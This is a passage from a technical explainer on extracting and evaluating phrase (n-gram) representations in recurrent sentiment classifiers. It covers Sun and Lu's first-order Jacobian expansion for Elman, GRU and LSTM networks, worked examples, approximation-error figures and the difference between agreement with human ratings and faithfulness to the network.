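# Reading and measuring n-gram representations in recurrent sentiment models

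## Recurrent sentiment models and the phrases inside them

Sentiment analysis classifies a text, such as a film or restaurant review, as expressing a positive or negative opinion. A recurrent neural network does this by processing the text one word at a time and updating a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. A final layer then turns the last hidden state into a score. The network does not store the earlier words, so the hidden state must contain any information it retains about phrases like "not good" or "used to be my favorite". Researchers have found several ways to extract these phrases from the network, first as vectors and then as single scores, and to check whether the scores are meaningful.

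They mostly studied the Elman network, the GRU and the LSTM, designs introduced between 1990 and 2014. Attention-based models have since replaced these designs in most language work, but some newer models still use recurrence. According to Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, open-weight families such as Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and Jamba combine attention with a recurrent state of fixed size. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) describes Mamba and RWKV as models built on a compressed recurrent state. Researchers also still study recurrent text classifiers through the geometry of their states, for instance in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

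### Three ways to update a state

Every recurrent network has the form

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector representing the $t$-th word, and $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$ are the hidden states before and after that word. The network applies $f$ with the same weights at every position. The starting state $h_0$ is usually all zeros. For the text "not good", the network computes $h_1$ from "not" and $h_0$, then $h_2$ from "good" and $h_1$. Because $h_1$ depends on "not", the earlier word can change the effect of "good".

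The three designs differ in $f$. The equations below omit the constant bias vectors, as *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence* (Sun and Lu, 2022) does. Matrices named $W$ multiply the current word, and matrices named $U$ multiply the previous state. The function $\tanh$ maps each entry of a vector to a value between −1 and 1, $\sigma$ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

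The Elman network is the plainest:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1}).$$

A simple recurrent network updates its state by adding the transformed word vector to the transformed previous state and squashing the result into a fixed range. It has no gate to control how much of the previous state it keeps.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, adds that control. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it for scoring pairs of English and French phrases, and they reported that an ordinary tanh unit without gates gave them no meaningful result. In Sun and Lu's version the equations are

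$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}),$$

$$n_t = \tanh(W_n x_t + r_t \odot U_n h_{t-1}),$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}.$$

The vector $n_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much the old state contributes to that candidate. When an entry of $r_t$ is near 0, the matching entry of the candidate depends almost entirely on the current word. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes the candidate with the old state. For example, if one entry of the state is 0.5 and its candidate is −0.8, then $z_t = 0.9$ gives a new value of 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.37, which is close to the old value. With $z_t = 0.1$ the new value is −0.67, which is close to the candidate. Each entry has its own gates, so some entries can follow the last word or two while others keep information from much earlier.

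Cho and colleagues apply the reset gate to $h_{t-1}$ before the matrix product, as $U_n(r_t \odot h_{t-1})$, while Sun and Lu apply it afterwards. The same verbal description fits both versions, so it is easy to miss that their Jacobians (the matrices of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old) differ.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, carries a second running vector, the cell state $c_t$:

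$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1}),$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1}),$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ (a vector, distinct from the function $f$) sets what fraction of each old cell entry remains. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. Because $h_t$ depends on $c_{t-1}$ as well as $h_{t-1}$, the LSTM fits the general form only when the two vectors are stacked into a single longer state, as Sun and Lu do.

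In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) write the same LSTM with a bias vector inside every $\sigma$ and $\tanh$. These biases do not belong to any word, so any method that divides the state between a phrase and everything else needs a rule for allocating them, and the choice of rule changes the phrase's score.

### From the last state to a verdict

The final layer is much simpler than the recurrence. It has one weight per entry of the hidden state, the readout vector $w$, and one constant $b$. In the notation of Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, its output after the last word $T$ is

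$$\text{logit} = w^\top h_T + b.$$

A logit above zero means positive sentiment. The function $\sigma$ converts the logit to a probability: 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. Some networks have two outputs, one for each class, and convert them to probabilities with a softmax. This is equivalent because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two outputs, so the difference between the two rows of weights serves as $w$. Not every network uses only the last state. The LSTM that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) tested in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* averages the hidden states of all positions before classifying.

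The rest of the subject depends on the readout being linear. If $h_T$ can be written as a sum of vectors, one for each phrase, then $w^\top h_T$ is exactly the sum of their separate scores. The probability does not split this way, so phrase scores are in units of logit. The difficulty is writing $h_T$ as such a sum, because the $\tanh$ functions and gates mix the phrases' contributions.

### Why the phrase and not the word

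An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so "good" is a unigram and "not good" is a bigram. The oldest kind of sentiment classifier uses only unigrams. It gives each word $j$ a weight $\beta_j$, then adds up the weights of the words in the text and a constant $b$. This is called a bag-of-words model because word order doesn't affect the score.

Such a model cannot handle "not", because no single weight for the word can make "not good" negative and "not bad" positive. If the model classifies the single words correctly, then $b + \beta_{good} > 0$ and $b + \beta_{bad} < 0$. Classifying "not good" as negative requires $b + \beta_{not} + \beta_{good} < 0$, so $\beta_{not}$ must be negative. Classifying "not bad" as positive requires $b + \beta_{not} + \beta_{bad} > 0$, so $\beta_{not}$ must also be positive, which is a contradiction.

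One fix is to give "not good" its own weight. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 500,000 most frequent n-grams of up to five words, and test error on Yelp reviews fell from 7.76% for single words to 4.36%. Their LSTM did worse than the n-grams, with an error of 5.26%. Murdoch and colleagues later got the opposite order on the same data, 4.6% for an LSTM and 5.7% for n-grams, so neither result is strong evidence that one method is better. Each n-gram has its own separate weight, so the weight for "not good" doesn't help with "not enjoyable" if that pair was rare in training. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) tested 21 positive sentences and their negations, and a Naive Bayes classifier with bigram features made the correct reversal in only four cases (19%).

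A recurrent network with gates can represent negation in general, as a hypothetical LSTM shows. Suppose two cell entries both receive new content of about +0.76 from "good" and −0.76 from "bad", with readout weights of +1 and −1 and output gates fully open. Normally the first entry's input gate is open and the second's is shut. A third entry, which "not" switches on, reverses the two gates for the next word. "Good" is then stored in the first entry and gives a logit of about +0.64, while "not good" is stored in the second and gives −0.64. The signs are reversed for "bad" and "not bad". The same rule covers every adjective because a gate multiplies, so what "not" left in the state scales what the next word adds. An Elman network has no such multiplication and must get the effect from the curve of the $\tanh$, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that their Elman network barely produced it.

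The ability to interpret phrases improves accuracy less than one might expect, at least on long reviews. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU classified 95.84% of Yelp test reviews correctly, compared with 93.57% for their bag-of-words model. On IMDB film reviews, the two were nearly level, at 89.63% and 89.47%. Shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about four percentage points. A weighted word count therefore gets most long reviews right, and the rest depend on phrases. The gap is wider on single sentences, which have fewer words to average over. Murdoch and colleagues report 87.2% for an LSTM and 83.2% for bag-of-words.

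The n-gram table is easier to read than the recurrent network because anyone can look up "not good" and see its weight. Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM for single sentences has a hidden state of 168 numbers, none of which is labeled with a phrase. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) does report some visible structure in trained networks, which settle into simple, low-dimensional states where position along an approximate line tracks the running verdict. But that verdict is a total, so it does not show that in "used to be my favorite" the first three words lower it and the last two raise it.

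### The reviews and their labels

Of the three collections of English reviews that recur in this research, only the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has human ratings for parts of a text. Socher and colleagues built it from short excerpts of film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. A parser split the 11,855 sentences into 215,154 different nested phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a 25-position slider that started at neutral. The raters saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence their ratings. Most left the slider at one of five main positions, which is why five classes are commonly used, from very negative to very positive. Most of the shorter phrases were rated neutral.

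SST has human ratings only for phrases in the parse tree. It therefore can't be used to check a network's score for a run of words that straddles two branches, although a recurrent network processes such a run like any other. Many researchers also train on the phrases. The standard two-class version, which leaves out neutral sentences, has 6,920 training sentences. Sun and Lu added the phrases labeled positive or negative, which gave them 98,794 training examples. A network trained this way has learned directly from human ratings of short phrases, so its phrase scores should resemble those ratings at least somewhat.

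The Yelp polarity dataset, from Zhang and colleagues, has 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews, split evenly between positive and negative, with an average length of 160.1 words by Murdoch and colleagues' count. One and two stars count as negative. Zhang and colleagues give the positive class as "3 and 4" stars, probably a slip, since Murdoch and colleagues describe it as four or five. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, known as IMDB, has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, all strongly positive or negative. Sun and Lu used a smaller selection, with 17,212 reviews for training and 4,363 for testing, so their IMDB accuracies are not directly comparable with others. Yelp and IMDB have only one label per review, so checking a phrase score against human ratings would require collecting new ones.

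### Agreement and faithfulness

Reading a phrase out of a recurrent network takes three steps: extracting a vector for the phrase from the hidden state, reducing that vector to one number (usually by multiplying it with the readout vector), and testing the number. The first two steps are mathematical operations that can be done on any network, even one with random weights, so only the test can show whether the result is useful. "Useful" has two meanings here, which are easy to confuse.

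A phrase's score can be judged by its agreement with people and by its faithfulness to the network. A score agrees with people if, for example, it is below zero for a phrase that raters call negative. SST makes this easy to check, and much of the published evidence concerns agreement. Faithfulness is the degree to which the score describes the computation that the network performs. If a method gives "not good" a score of −1.5, faithfulness concerns whether the network's prediction depended on that quantity.

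A method's phrase scores can agree with human ratings without being faithful to the network, and they can be faithful without agreeing. A method could score phrases sensibly because the word vectors already separate good words from bad ones, even if the network makes its predictions in some other way. Conversely, Yelp reviewers write things like "zero stars", so a network trained on their reviews may have learned to treat "zero" as a strong signal, though no rater who saw the word alone would agree. A faithful score would show this, which makes it better than a score that matches the ratings. Someone who checks only against human ratings would count the disagreement as an error of the method and might "fix" it.

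Testing faithfulness means changing something inside the network and watching the output. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did this with a GRU that learned its own starting state. Part of that starting state lay in two directions along which words such as "extremely" push the network's state. When they removed only that part, accuracy on the test set fell by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Removing the part that lay in two random directions had no effect. The drop is tiny, but it is evidence, obtained without human ratings, that the network uses the first two directions.

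## Extracting n-gram vectors by expanding the recurrence

Sun and Lu replace the update function $f$, which contains nonlinear $\tanh$ functions and gates, with a linear approximation. The hidden state then becomes a sum of vectors, one for each n-gram that ends at the current word. The calculation uses the trained weights unchanged, so it needs no further training or human ratings.

An earlier version of the work, *Sequence-Level Features: How GRU and LSTM Cells Capture N-grams*, received ratings of 4, 3, 5, 6 and 4 at the machine learning conference ICLR 2021, which rejected it. *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2021 OpenReview Data*, by evanzd, lists an average rating of 5.367 for that year's submissions. Sun and Lu published the later paper in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The ratings are weak evidence about the method, since anyone can check the derivation line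 by line.

### A straight-line version of the update

For a given word $x_t$, the new state depends only on the previous state. Near any chosen point, a smooth function is close to its tangent line. For a single number $h$ near zero, this means $f(h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,h$. The same holds for vectors, with the Jacobian in place of the slope $f'(0)$. Sun and Lu choose the zero vector as the point, which gives

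$$h_t = f(x_t, 0) + \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right|_{h_{t-1}=0} h_{t-1} + R_t.$$

The remainder $R_t$ is everything that the tangent line misses. It becomes negligible compared with $h_{t-1}$ as $h_{t-1}$ approaches zero. Now write

$$g(x_t) = f(x_t, 0), \qquad A(x_t) = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right|_{h_{t-1}=0}.$$

Dropping the remainder leaves the first-order expansion:

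$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}.$$

The vector $g(x_t)$ is the hidden state that the network would reach if $x_t$ were the entire text. The matrix $A(x_t)$ describes how the word changes the existing state. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which entry $j$ of the new state changes with entry $k$ of the old one. Sun and Lu's sentiment models have 300 hidden entries, so each word has a matrix of 90,000 numbers.

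Expanding around the zero state is convenient because $g$ and $A$ then depend only on the current word. "Good" has the same vector and matrix in every sentence, so one could compute both once and store them. Expanding around another state would give a different matrix for the same word. The approximation may be more accurate around another state, though, because the hidden state is rarely zero in the middle of a review.

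### From one step to a sum of phrases

The approximation still contains $h_{t-1}$, but the same formula applies to $h_{t-1}$ in turn. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the first three states are

$$h_1 = g(x_1),$$

$$h_2 \approx g(x_2) + A(x_2)\,g(x_1),$$

$$h_3 \approx g(x_3) + A(x_3)\,g(x_2) + A(x_3)A(x_2)\,g(x_1).$$

The pattern continues for longer texts. Each earlier word $x_i$ contributes its own vector $g(x_i)$, multiplied by the matrix of every word that came after it. This product is the n-gram vector for the words from $i$ to $t$:

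$$v_{i:t} = A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{i+1})\,g(x_i), \qquad v_{t:t} = g(x_t).$$

The context vector is the sum of all of them, and it approximates the hidden state:

$$\hat h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_{i:t} \approx h_t.$$

The name "n-gram vector" can be misleading because the vector leaves out the later words' own contributions. For the text "not good", the bigram vector is $v_{1:2} = A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$, which is the vector of "not" after "good" has transformed it. The contribution of "good" itself, $g(\text{good})$, is the separate term $v_{2:2}$, and the effect of the whole phrase on the state is the sum of the two. Sun and Lu similarly note that, for a whole text, $v_{1:t}$ amounts to a version of the first word weighted by the later words, so they use the full sum to represent the text.

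Every n-gram in the sum ends at the same word. After "not good at all", the context vector contains vectors for "all", "at all", "good at all" and "not good at all", but none for "not good". That vector existed after the second word, but multiplying by $A(\text{at})$ and then $A(\text{all})$ turned it into the vector of the full phrase. To study the effect of "not good" in the middle of a review, a reader can either examine $v_{i:t}$ at the moment the phrase ends or follow it to the last word, where it represents a much longer n-gram.

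### The Elman network and a worked example

In the Elman network, $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$. Setting the old state to zero gives

$$g(x_t) = \tanh(W x_t).$$

For the Jacobian, the chain rule multiplies the slope of $\tanh$ by $U$. The slope of $\tanh$ at any point $a$ is $1 - \tanh^2(a)$, and $\tanh(W x_t)$ is just $g(x_t)$, so

$$A(x_t) = \mathrm{diag}\left[1 - g(x_t)^2\right] U.$$

Here the square applies to each entry separately, and $\mathrm{diag}$ places a vector's entries on the diagonal of a matrix that is otherwise zero. Multiplying $U$ by this matrix scales the rows of $U$. If an entry of $g(x_t)$ is near 1 or −1, the corresponding row shrinks to nearly zero, because the $\tanh$ is saturated and earlier words can barely change its output.

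An invented network with two hidden entries shows the whole calculation. Let $g(\text{not}) = (-0.6, 0.6)$ and $g(\text{good}) = (0, 0.9)$, and let $U$ be the identity matrix $I$, which leaves any vector unchanged. Then

$$A(\text{good}) = \mathrm{diag}(1 - 0,\; 1 - 0.81) = \mathrm{diag}(1,\; 0.19),$$

$$v_{1:2} = (1 \times (-0.6),\; 0.19 \times 0.6) = (-0.6,\; 0.114).$$

"Good" leaves the first entry of "not" alone and removes most of the second. Adding $g(\text{good})$ gives the context vector $(-0.6, 1.014)$.

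The network computes the true state by adding $h_1 = g(\text{not})$ to the input from "good" and then applying $\tanh$. That input is about $(0, 1.472)$, since $\tanh(1.472) \approx 0.9$. The true state is therefore $(\tanh(-0.6), \tanh(2.072))$, or about $(-0.537, 0.969)$. The distance between the two vectors is 0.078 and the true state has a length of 1.108, so the error is 7%.

Doubling the recurrent matrix to $U = 2I$ makes the approximation much worse. The bigram vector becomes $(-1.2, 0.228)$ and the context vector $(-1.2, 1.128)$, while the true state is $(-0.834, 0.990)$. The error is now 30%. Both entries of the context vector lie outside the range of $\tanh$, so no Elman network could be in that state. This happens because the tangent line used in the approximation keeps rising or falling where $\tanh$ flattens out. One entry was already slightly out of range with $U = I$.

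In this scheme, a bigram's vector depends on word order. With $U = I$, the vector for "good not" is $A(\text{not})\,g(\text{good}) = \mathrm{diag}(0.64, 0.64)\,(0, 0.9) = (0, 0.576)$, which is very different from the vector for "not good".

The Elman formula also handles opposites poorly. Suppose $g(\text{bad}) = (0, -0.9)$, the negative of $g(\text{good})$. Squaring removes the minus sign, so $A(\text{bad}) = A(\text{good})$, and "not bad" gets exactly the same bigram vector as "not good". More generally, the current word can only scale down the rows of $U$, never reverse them. Real word vectors are not exact negatives of each other, so a trained network will show some difference between the two phrases. But to first order, an Elman network has limited ability to give "not" opposite effects before "good" and "bad".

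### The GRU

The gates of the GRU give $A$ more to work with. Let a bar mark the value that each part takes for the current word when the old state is zero:

$$\bar r = \sigma(W_r x_t), \qquad \bar z = \sigma(W_z x_t), \qquad \bar n = \tanh(W_n x_t).$$

The GRU's update is $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$. With a zero old state the last part vanishes, which leaves

$$g(x_t) = (1 - \bar z) \odot \bar n.$$

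To find $A$, differentiate the update with the product rule. The old state affects the result through the candidate, through the update gate and through direct copying:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \mathrm{diag}[1 - z_t]\,\frac{\partial n_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \mathrm{diag}[h_{t-1} - n_t]\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \mathrm{diag}[z_t].$$

Now set $h_{t-1} = 0$. The slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$, so the derivative of the update gate is $\mathrm{diag}[\bar z \odot (1 - \bar z)]\,U_z$. The candidate contains the product $r_t \odot U_n h_{t-1}$, in which both factors depend on the old state. The derivative of $r_t$ comes multiplied by $U_n h_{t-1}$, which is zero here, and only $\mathrm{diag}[\bar r]\,U_n$ survives. Putting the parts together gives

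$$A(x_t) = \mathrm{diag}\left[(1 - \bar z) \odot (1 - \bar n^2) \odot \bar r\right] U_n \;-\; \mathrm{diag}\left[\bar n \odot \bar z \odot (1 - \bar z)\right] U_z \;+\; \mathrm{diag}[\bar z],$$

in agreement with Sun and Lu's formula.

The part with $U_z$ matters most for negation because it contains $\bar n$ unsquared, and so changes sign when the candidate does. For example, suppose a GRU has a single hidden entry, with $U_n = 0$ and $U_z = 4$. Suppose also that "good" and "bad" both give an update gate of 0.5 in an empty state, with candidates of 0.8 and −0.8. Then $A(\text{good}) = 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 4 = -0.3$, while $A(\text{bad}) = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$. If $g(\text{not}) = 0.2$, the bigram vector is −0.06 for "not good" and +0.26 for "not bad", so its sign depends on the word after "not".

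This works because "not" raises the update gate, so the network takes in less of the next word's candidate. This lowers the state if the candidate is positive and raises it if the candidate is negative. Although the bigram vector $v_{1:2}$ is formally "not" transformed by "good", it can also include the change that "not" made to the effect of "good", while $v_{2:2}$ stays fixed at the value "good" has on its own.

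The matrix $U_r$, through which earlier words control the reset gate, does not appear in $A$. Sun and Lu define the slope of the reset gate along with the others, but their formula for $A$ does not use it. If a trained GRU relies on "not" closing a reset gate at the next word, that effect is missing from the first-order vectors and falls entirely in the remainder.

### The LSTM

For the LSTM, Sun and Lu expand the stacked state, which has length $2d$ when the hidden state has $d$ entries. The letter $g$ already stands for the function $g(x_t)$, so let $m_t$ be the new content that the LSTM equations called $g_t$. With both old vectors at zero, the gates are $\bar i = \sigma(W_i x_t)$, $\bar f = \sigma(W_f x_t)$ and $\bar o = \sigma(W_o x_t)$, and the new content is $\bar m = \tanh(W_g x_t)$. The word on its own produces

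$$g(x_t) = \begin{bmatrix} \bar c \\ \bar h \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \bar c = \bar i \odot \bar m, \qquad \bar h = \bar o \odot \tanh(\bar c).$$

The Jacobian has four blocks, each of size $d \times d$:

$$A(x_t) = \begin{bmatrix} B & D \\ E & F \end{bmatrix}.$$

The top row says how the new cell depends on the old cell ($B$) and on the old hidden state ($D$). Differentiating $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot m_t$ at zero gives

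$$B = \mathrm{diag}[\bar f],$$

$$D = \mathrm{diag}\left[\bar m \odot \bar i \odot (1 - \bar i)\right] U_i + \mathrm{diag}\left[\bar i \odot (1 - \bar m^2)\right] U_g.$$

The bottom row does the same for the new hidden state, $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. A change in the old state reaches it through the new cell, and a change in the old hidden state also reaches it through the output gate:

$$E = \mathrm{diag}\left[\bar o \odot (1 - \tanh^2(\bar c))\right] B,$$

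$$F = \mathrm{diag}\left[\bar o \odot (1 - \tanh^2(\bar c))\right] D + \mathrm{diag}\left[\tanh(\bar c) \odot \bar o \odot (1 - \bar o)\right] U_o.$$

The forget gate's matrix $U_f$ is missing for the same reason as $U_r$ in the GRU. The forget gate multiplies the old cell, which is zero at the point of expansion. Each word still sets its own forget gate through $\bar f$, but earlier words no longer influence that gate.

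The n-gram vector now has a cell half and a hidden half. Sun and Lu keep only the hidden half, because the readout vector has no weights for the cell half. One must not discard the cell half too early, though. The hidden half of the vector for "not good" is

$$v^h_{1:2} = E\,\bar c(\text{not}) + F\,\bar h(\text{not}),$$

with $E$ and $F$ taken from "good". It depends on what "not" left in the cell, and for longer phrases the cell is the main route by which early words survive. The multiplication has to run with all $2d$ entries until the last word.

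The block $D$ can represent the kind of negation a gate produces. Its $U_i$ term multiplies the new content of "good" by the change that "not" makes to the input gate. But the factor $\bar i \odot (1 - \bar i)$ is close to zero when the gate is nearly open or nearly shut, so the approximation fails for gates that behave like switches. Suppose the total input to an input gate is 5 for "good" alone and −5 for "good" after "not". The gate falls from 0.993 to 0.007, but the tangent line at 5 has a slope of only 0.0066, so it predicts a fall to 0.927 and misses nearly all of the reversal. For a gentler gate whose input goes from 1 to −1, the true fall is from 0.731 to 0.269, and the tangent line gives 0.338. First-order vectors can therefore capture a modifier that adjusts the gates moderately but miss one that flips them completely.

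### Biases and the starting state

The formulas so far have no biases, but most trained networks do. In the Elman network and the LSTM, we add each bias to the word's own input inside its $\sigma$ or $\tanh$, so $\tanh(W x_t)$ becomes $\tanh(W x_t + b)$, and the formulas for $A$ keep their form. The biases are therefore part of every word's $g$ and $A$, so even a word whose vector is all zeros has a nonzero $g$.

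The GRU needs more care, because the result depends on where the bias sits. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, puts one inside the product with the reset gate:

$$n_t = \tanh\left(W_n x_t + b_n + r_t \odot (U_n h_{t-1} + b_{hn})\right).$$

The quantity next to $r_t$ is now $b_{hn}$, and no longer zero, when the old state is zero. Earlier words can therefore influence the candidate by way of the reset gate even at first order, and $A$ gains the term

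$$\mathrm{diag}\left[(1 - \bar z) \odot (1 - \bar n^2) \odot b_{hn} \odot \bar r \odot (1 - \bar r)\right] U_r,$$

with $\bar n$ now including both biases. The term need not be small. When the bias is 0.5 and the reset gate is half open, $U_r$ gets a weight of 0.125 and $U_n$ a weight of 0.5, before the factors that the two have in common.

Other versions of the GRU have no such term. In the version taught in the University of Illinois' *CS546 Machine Learning in NLP*, the reset gate is applied before the matrix product, as in Cho and colleagues' original, and the bias is outside the gate. The derivative of the reset gate is then multiplied by $h_{t-1}$, which is zero, so the term vanishes with or without biases. In the candidate's part of $A$, $\mathrm{diag}[\bar r]\,U_n$ also becomes $U_n\,\mathrm{diag}[\bar r]$, so the gate scales the columns of the matrix instead of the rows. Copying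 a printed formula without checking it against the code may therefore give the wrong vectors, and it is safer to let the software differentiate the network's own update function.

The derivation assumes that the starting state $h_0$ is zero. If the network learns a nonzero starting state, the sum has an extra term, $A(x_t)\cdots A(x_1)\,h_0$, that doesn't belong to any word in the text.

### The procedure

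There is no need to multiply out every product of matrices. Each n-gram vector comes from the one that ended a word earlier, since $v_{i:t} = A(x_t)\,v_{i:t-1}$. A program can therefore keep a list of vectors and update the whole list at every word:

```
V = empty list
for t = 1 to T:
    g = f(x_t, 0)
    A = Jacobian of f(x_t, h) with respect to h, at h = 0
    replace every vector v in V with A v
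    append g to V
context = sum of the vectors in V
```

When the loop ends, the $i$-th vector in the list is $v_{i:T}$. For an LSTM, $f$ acts on the stacked state, and the program keeps only the hidden half of each vector after the loop. To read a phrase that ends mid-text, one saves a copy of the list at that word. A text of 160 words requires 12,720 matrix-vector multiplications, which takes little compute.

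A two-word text is useful for checking the code, because the first state has no approximation error. If the program multiplies $g(x_1)$ by a small number before the second step, the context vector should almost exactly match the network's real output from that shrunken state, and if it doesn't, the Jacobian is wrong.

### Matrices as word meanings

Sun and Lu also give an algebraic argument for this form, separate from the calculus. They argue that a good representation of phrases should be associative, so that combining "not very" with "good" gives the same result as combining "not" with "very good". Adding the empty phrase should also change nothing. A set with an operation that satisfies both conditions is called a monoid. Square matrices form a monoid under multiplication, with the identity matrix as the empty phrase. Since $AB$ generally differs from $BA$, the product also depends on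 word order.

This suggests giving each word $x$ a matrix $M_x$ and representing a phrase by the product of its words' matrices, with each new word multiplying from the left. To turn the product into a vector, one applies it to a fixed vector $u$:

$$M_{x_t} \cdots M_{x_{i+1}}\,M_{x_i}\,u.$$

This is the n-gram vector with $A(x)$ as the word's matrix and $M_{x_i} u$ in place of $g(x_i)$. The recurrent version is somewhat more flexible, because $g$ does not have to be the product of the word's matrix and a shared vector.

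The argument makes the formula look less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that language works this way. Associativity is a questionable requirement for representing meaning. In "old men and women", "old" can apply to the men alone or to both, and a representation that ignores grouping can't distinguish the two readings. The algebra suits a recurrent network better than it suits English, because the network processes words strictly from left to right, without grouping them.

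Linguists had already represented words as matrices, but with the matrix and vector roles reversed. In a model by Baroni and Zamparelli, which Sun and Lu list among the precursors, an adjective is a matrix and the noun after it is a vector, so the modifier acts on the noun. In the recurrent expansion of "not good", the later word "good" supplies the matrix and "not" supplies the vector, because the network processes words in order, regardless of the phrase's grammar.

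### How large the error is

Sun and Lu measured how well the expansion predicts the states of trained networks on the SST test sentences. At each word they took the network's true previous state, computed $g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$, and compared the result with the true next state. The error is the length of the difference divided by the length of the true state. They repeated this with a stronger setting of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The averages were:

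| Network | Weight decay 0.00001 | Weight decay 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| GRU | 21.7% | 15.1% |
| LSTM | 46.6% | 33.3% |

These are large errors for a single step. Stronger weight decay reduces them by roughly a third because smaller recurrent weights keep the inputs to the $\tanh$ functions and gates near the point of expansion, where the tangent line is accurate. This is also why $U = I$ gave a smaller error than $U = 2I$ in the worked example. However, the stronger penalty produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone interpret an existing one. Sun and Lu also don't report accuracies alongside these errors, so readers can't tell how much the penalty reduces accuracy.

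The networks may also have been unusually favorable cases. Sun and Lu trained their standard recurrent networks with spectral normalization, which divides a weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. It would turn the matrix $2I$ from the worked example into $I$. A network trained without this limit could have larger recurrent weights and a worse fit.

The LSTM's error is about twice the GRU's, probably because of the cell state. The hidden entries of all three networks stay between −1 and 1, but a cell entry can grow well beyond that as the network adds to it word after word. Suppose an old cell entry is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the output gate is fully open and the current word adds nothing. The true hidden entry is $\tanh(1.8) \approx 0.95$, but the expansion gives 1.8.

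All of these figures start each step from the true previous state, whereas the n-gram vectors never see a true state after the first word. Their errors can build up. Subtracting the approximate recurrence from the exact one gives

$$h_t - \hat h_t = A(x_t)\left(h_{t-1} - \hat h_{t-1}\right) + R_t.$$

Each word's matrix transforms the error so far, and the word adds a new remainder, so whether the total error keeps growing depends on the matrices. If each remainder has length at most 0.2 and each matrix at least halves the length of any vector, the total error stays below 0.4. If the matrices shrink vectors by only a tenth, the limit is 2. If they stretch vectors, there may be no limit.

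The effect appears with just three words. We add "very" to the two-entry example with $U = I$ and set $g(\text{very}) = (0.5, 0)$. After "not very good", the n-gram vectors are $(-0.45, 0.114)$ for the whole phrase, $(0.5, 0)$ for "very good" and $(0, 0.9)$ for "good". Their sum is $(0.05, 1.014)$, but the true state is about $(-0.051, 0.965)$, so the error is 12% and the first entry has the wrong sign. The last step has an error of only 4% when measured from the true state after "not very", as Sun and Lu did.

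Sun and Lu acknowledge that the accumulated errors can be large, "particularly for LSTM", and that the expansion cannot fully replace the network. They argue that the vectors can still help people understand how the network handles phrases. That is reasonable, since an approximation can be useful, and an error in the state need not affect the sentiment score much if it is nearly orthogonal to the readout vector. But with a remainder this large, the derivation alone does not establish that the vectors describe how the network computes the sentiment score. When the expansion misses a third to a half of an LSTM's state at every step, the important interactions could be in the part it leaves out.

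The remainder can be avoided by designing a network whose update is already affine in the hidden state. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) describes a recurrent network with no $\tanh$ or gates, in which each input selects its own matrix and vector. Its update is exactly $g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$, so each input's contribution to the output can be computed exactly, and the paper reports reasonable performance on text modeling. This approach only works if the architecture can be chosen before training. For a GRU or LSTM that is already trained, the first-order vectors remain approximations.

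## Separating a phrase's contribution from its context

Other methods avoid the error of the first-order expansion by running the network on the full text, recording its states and dividing them among the words, so that the parts add up to the true output. But an LSTM multiplies its gates by its content, and when two words each supply one factor of a product, the network's equations don't determine how much of the result belongs to each word. Every method therefore needs a rule for dividing the product, and different rules can give the same word's contribution opposite signs. Two simpler methods, occlusion and direct feed, use only the network's outputs for altered texts.

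### Dividing the cell state among the words

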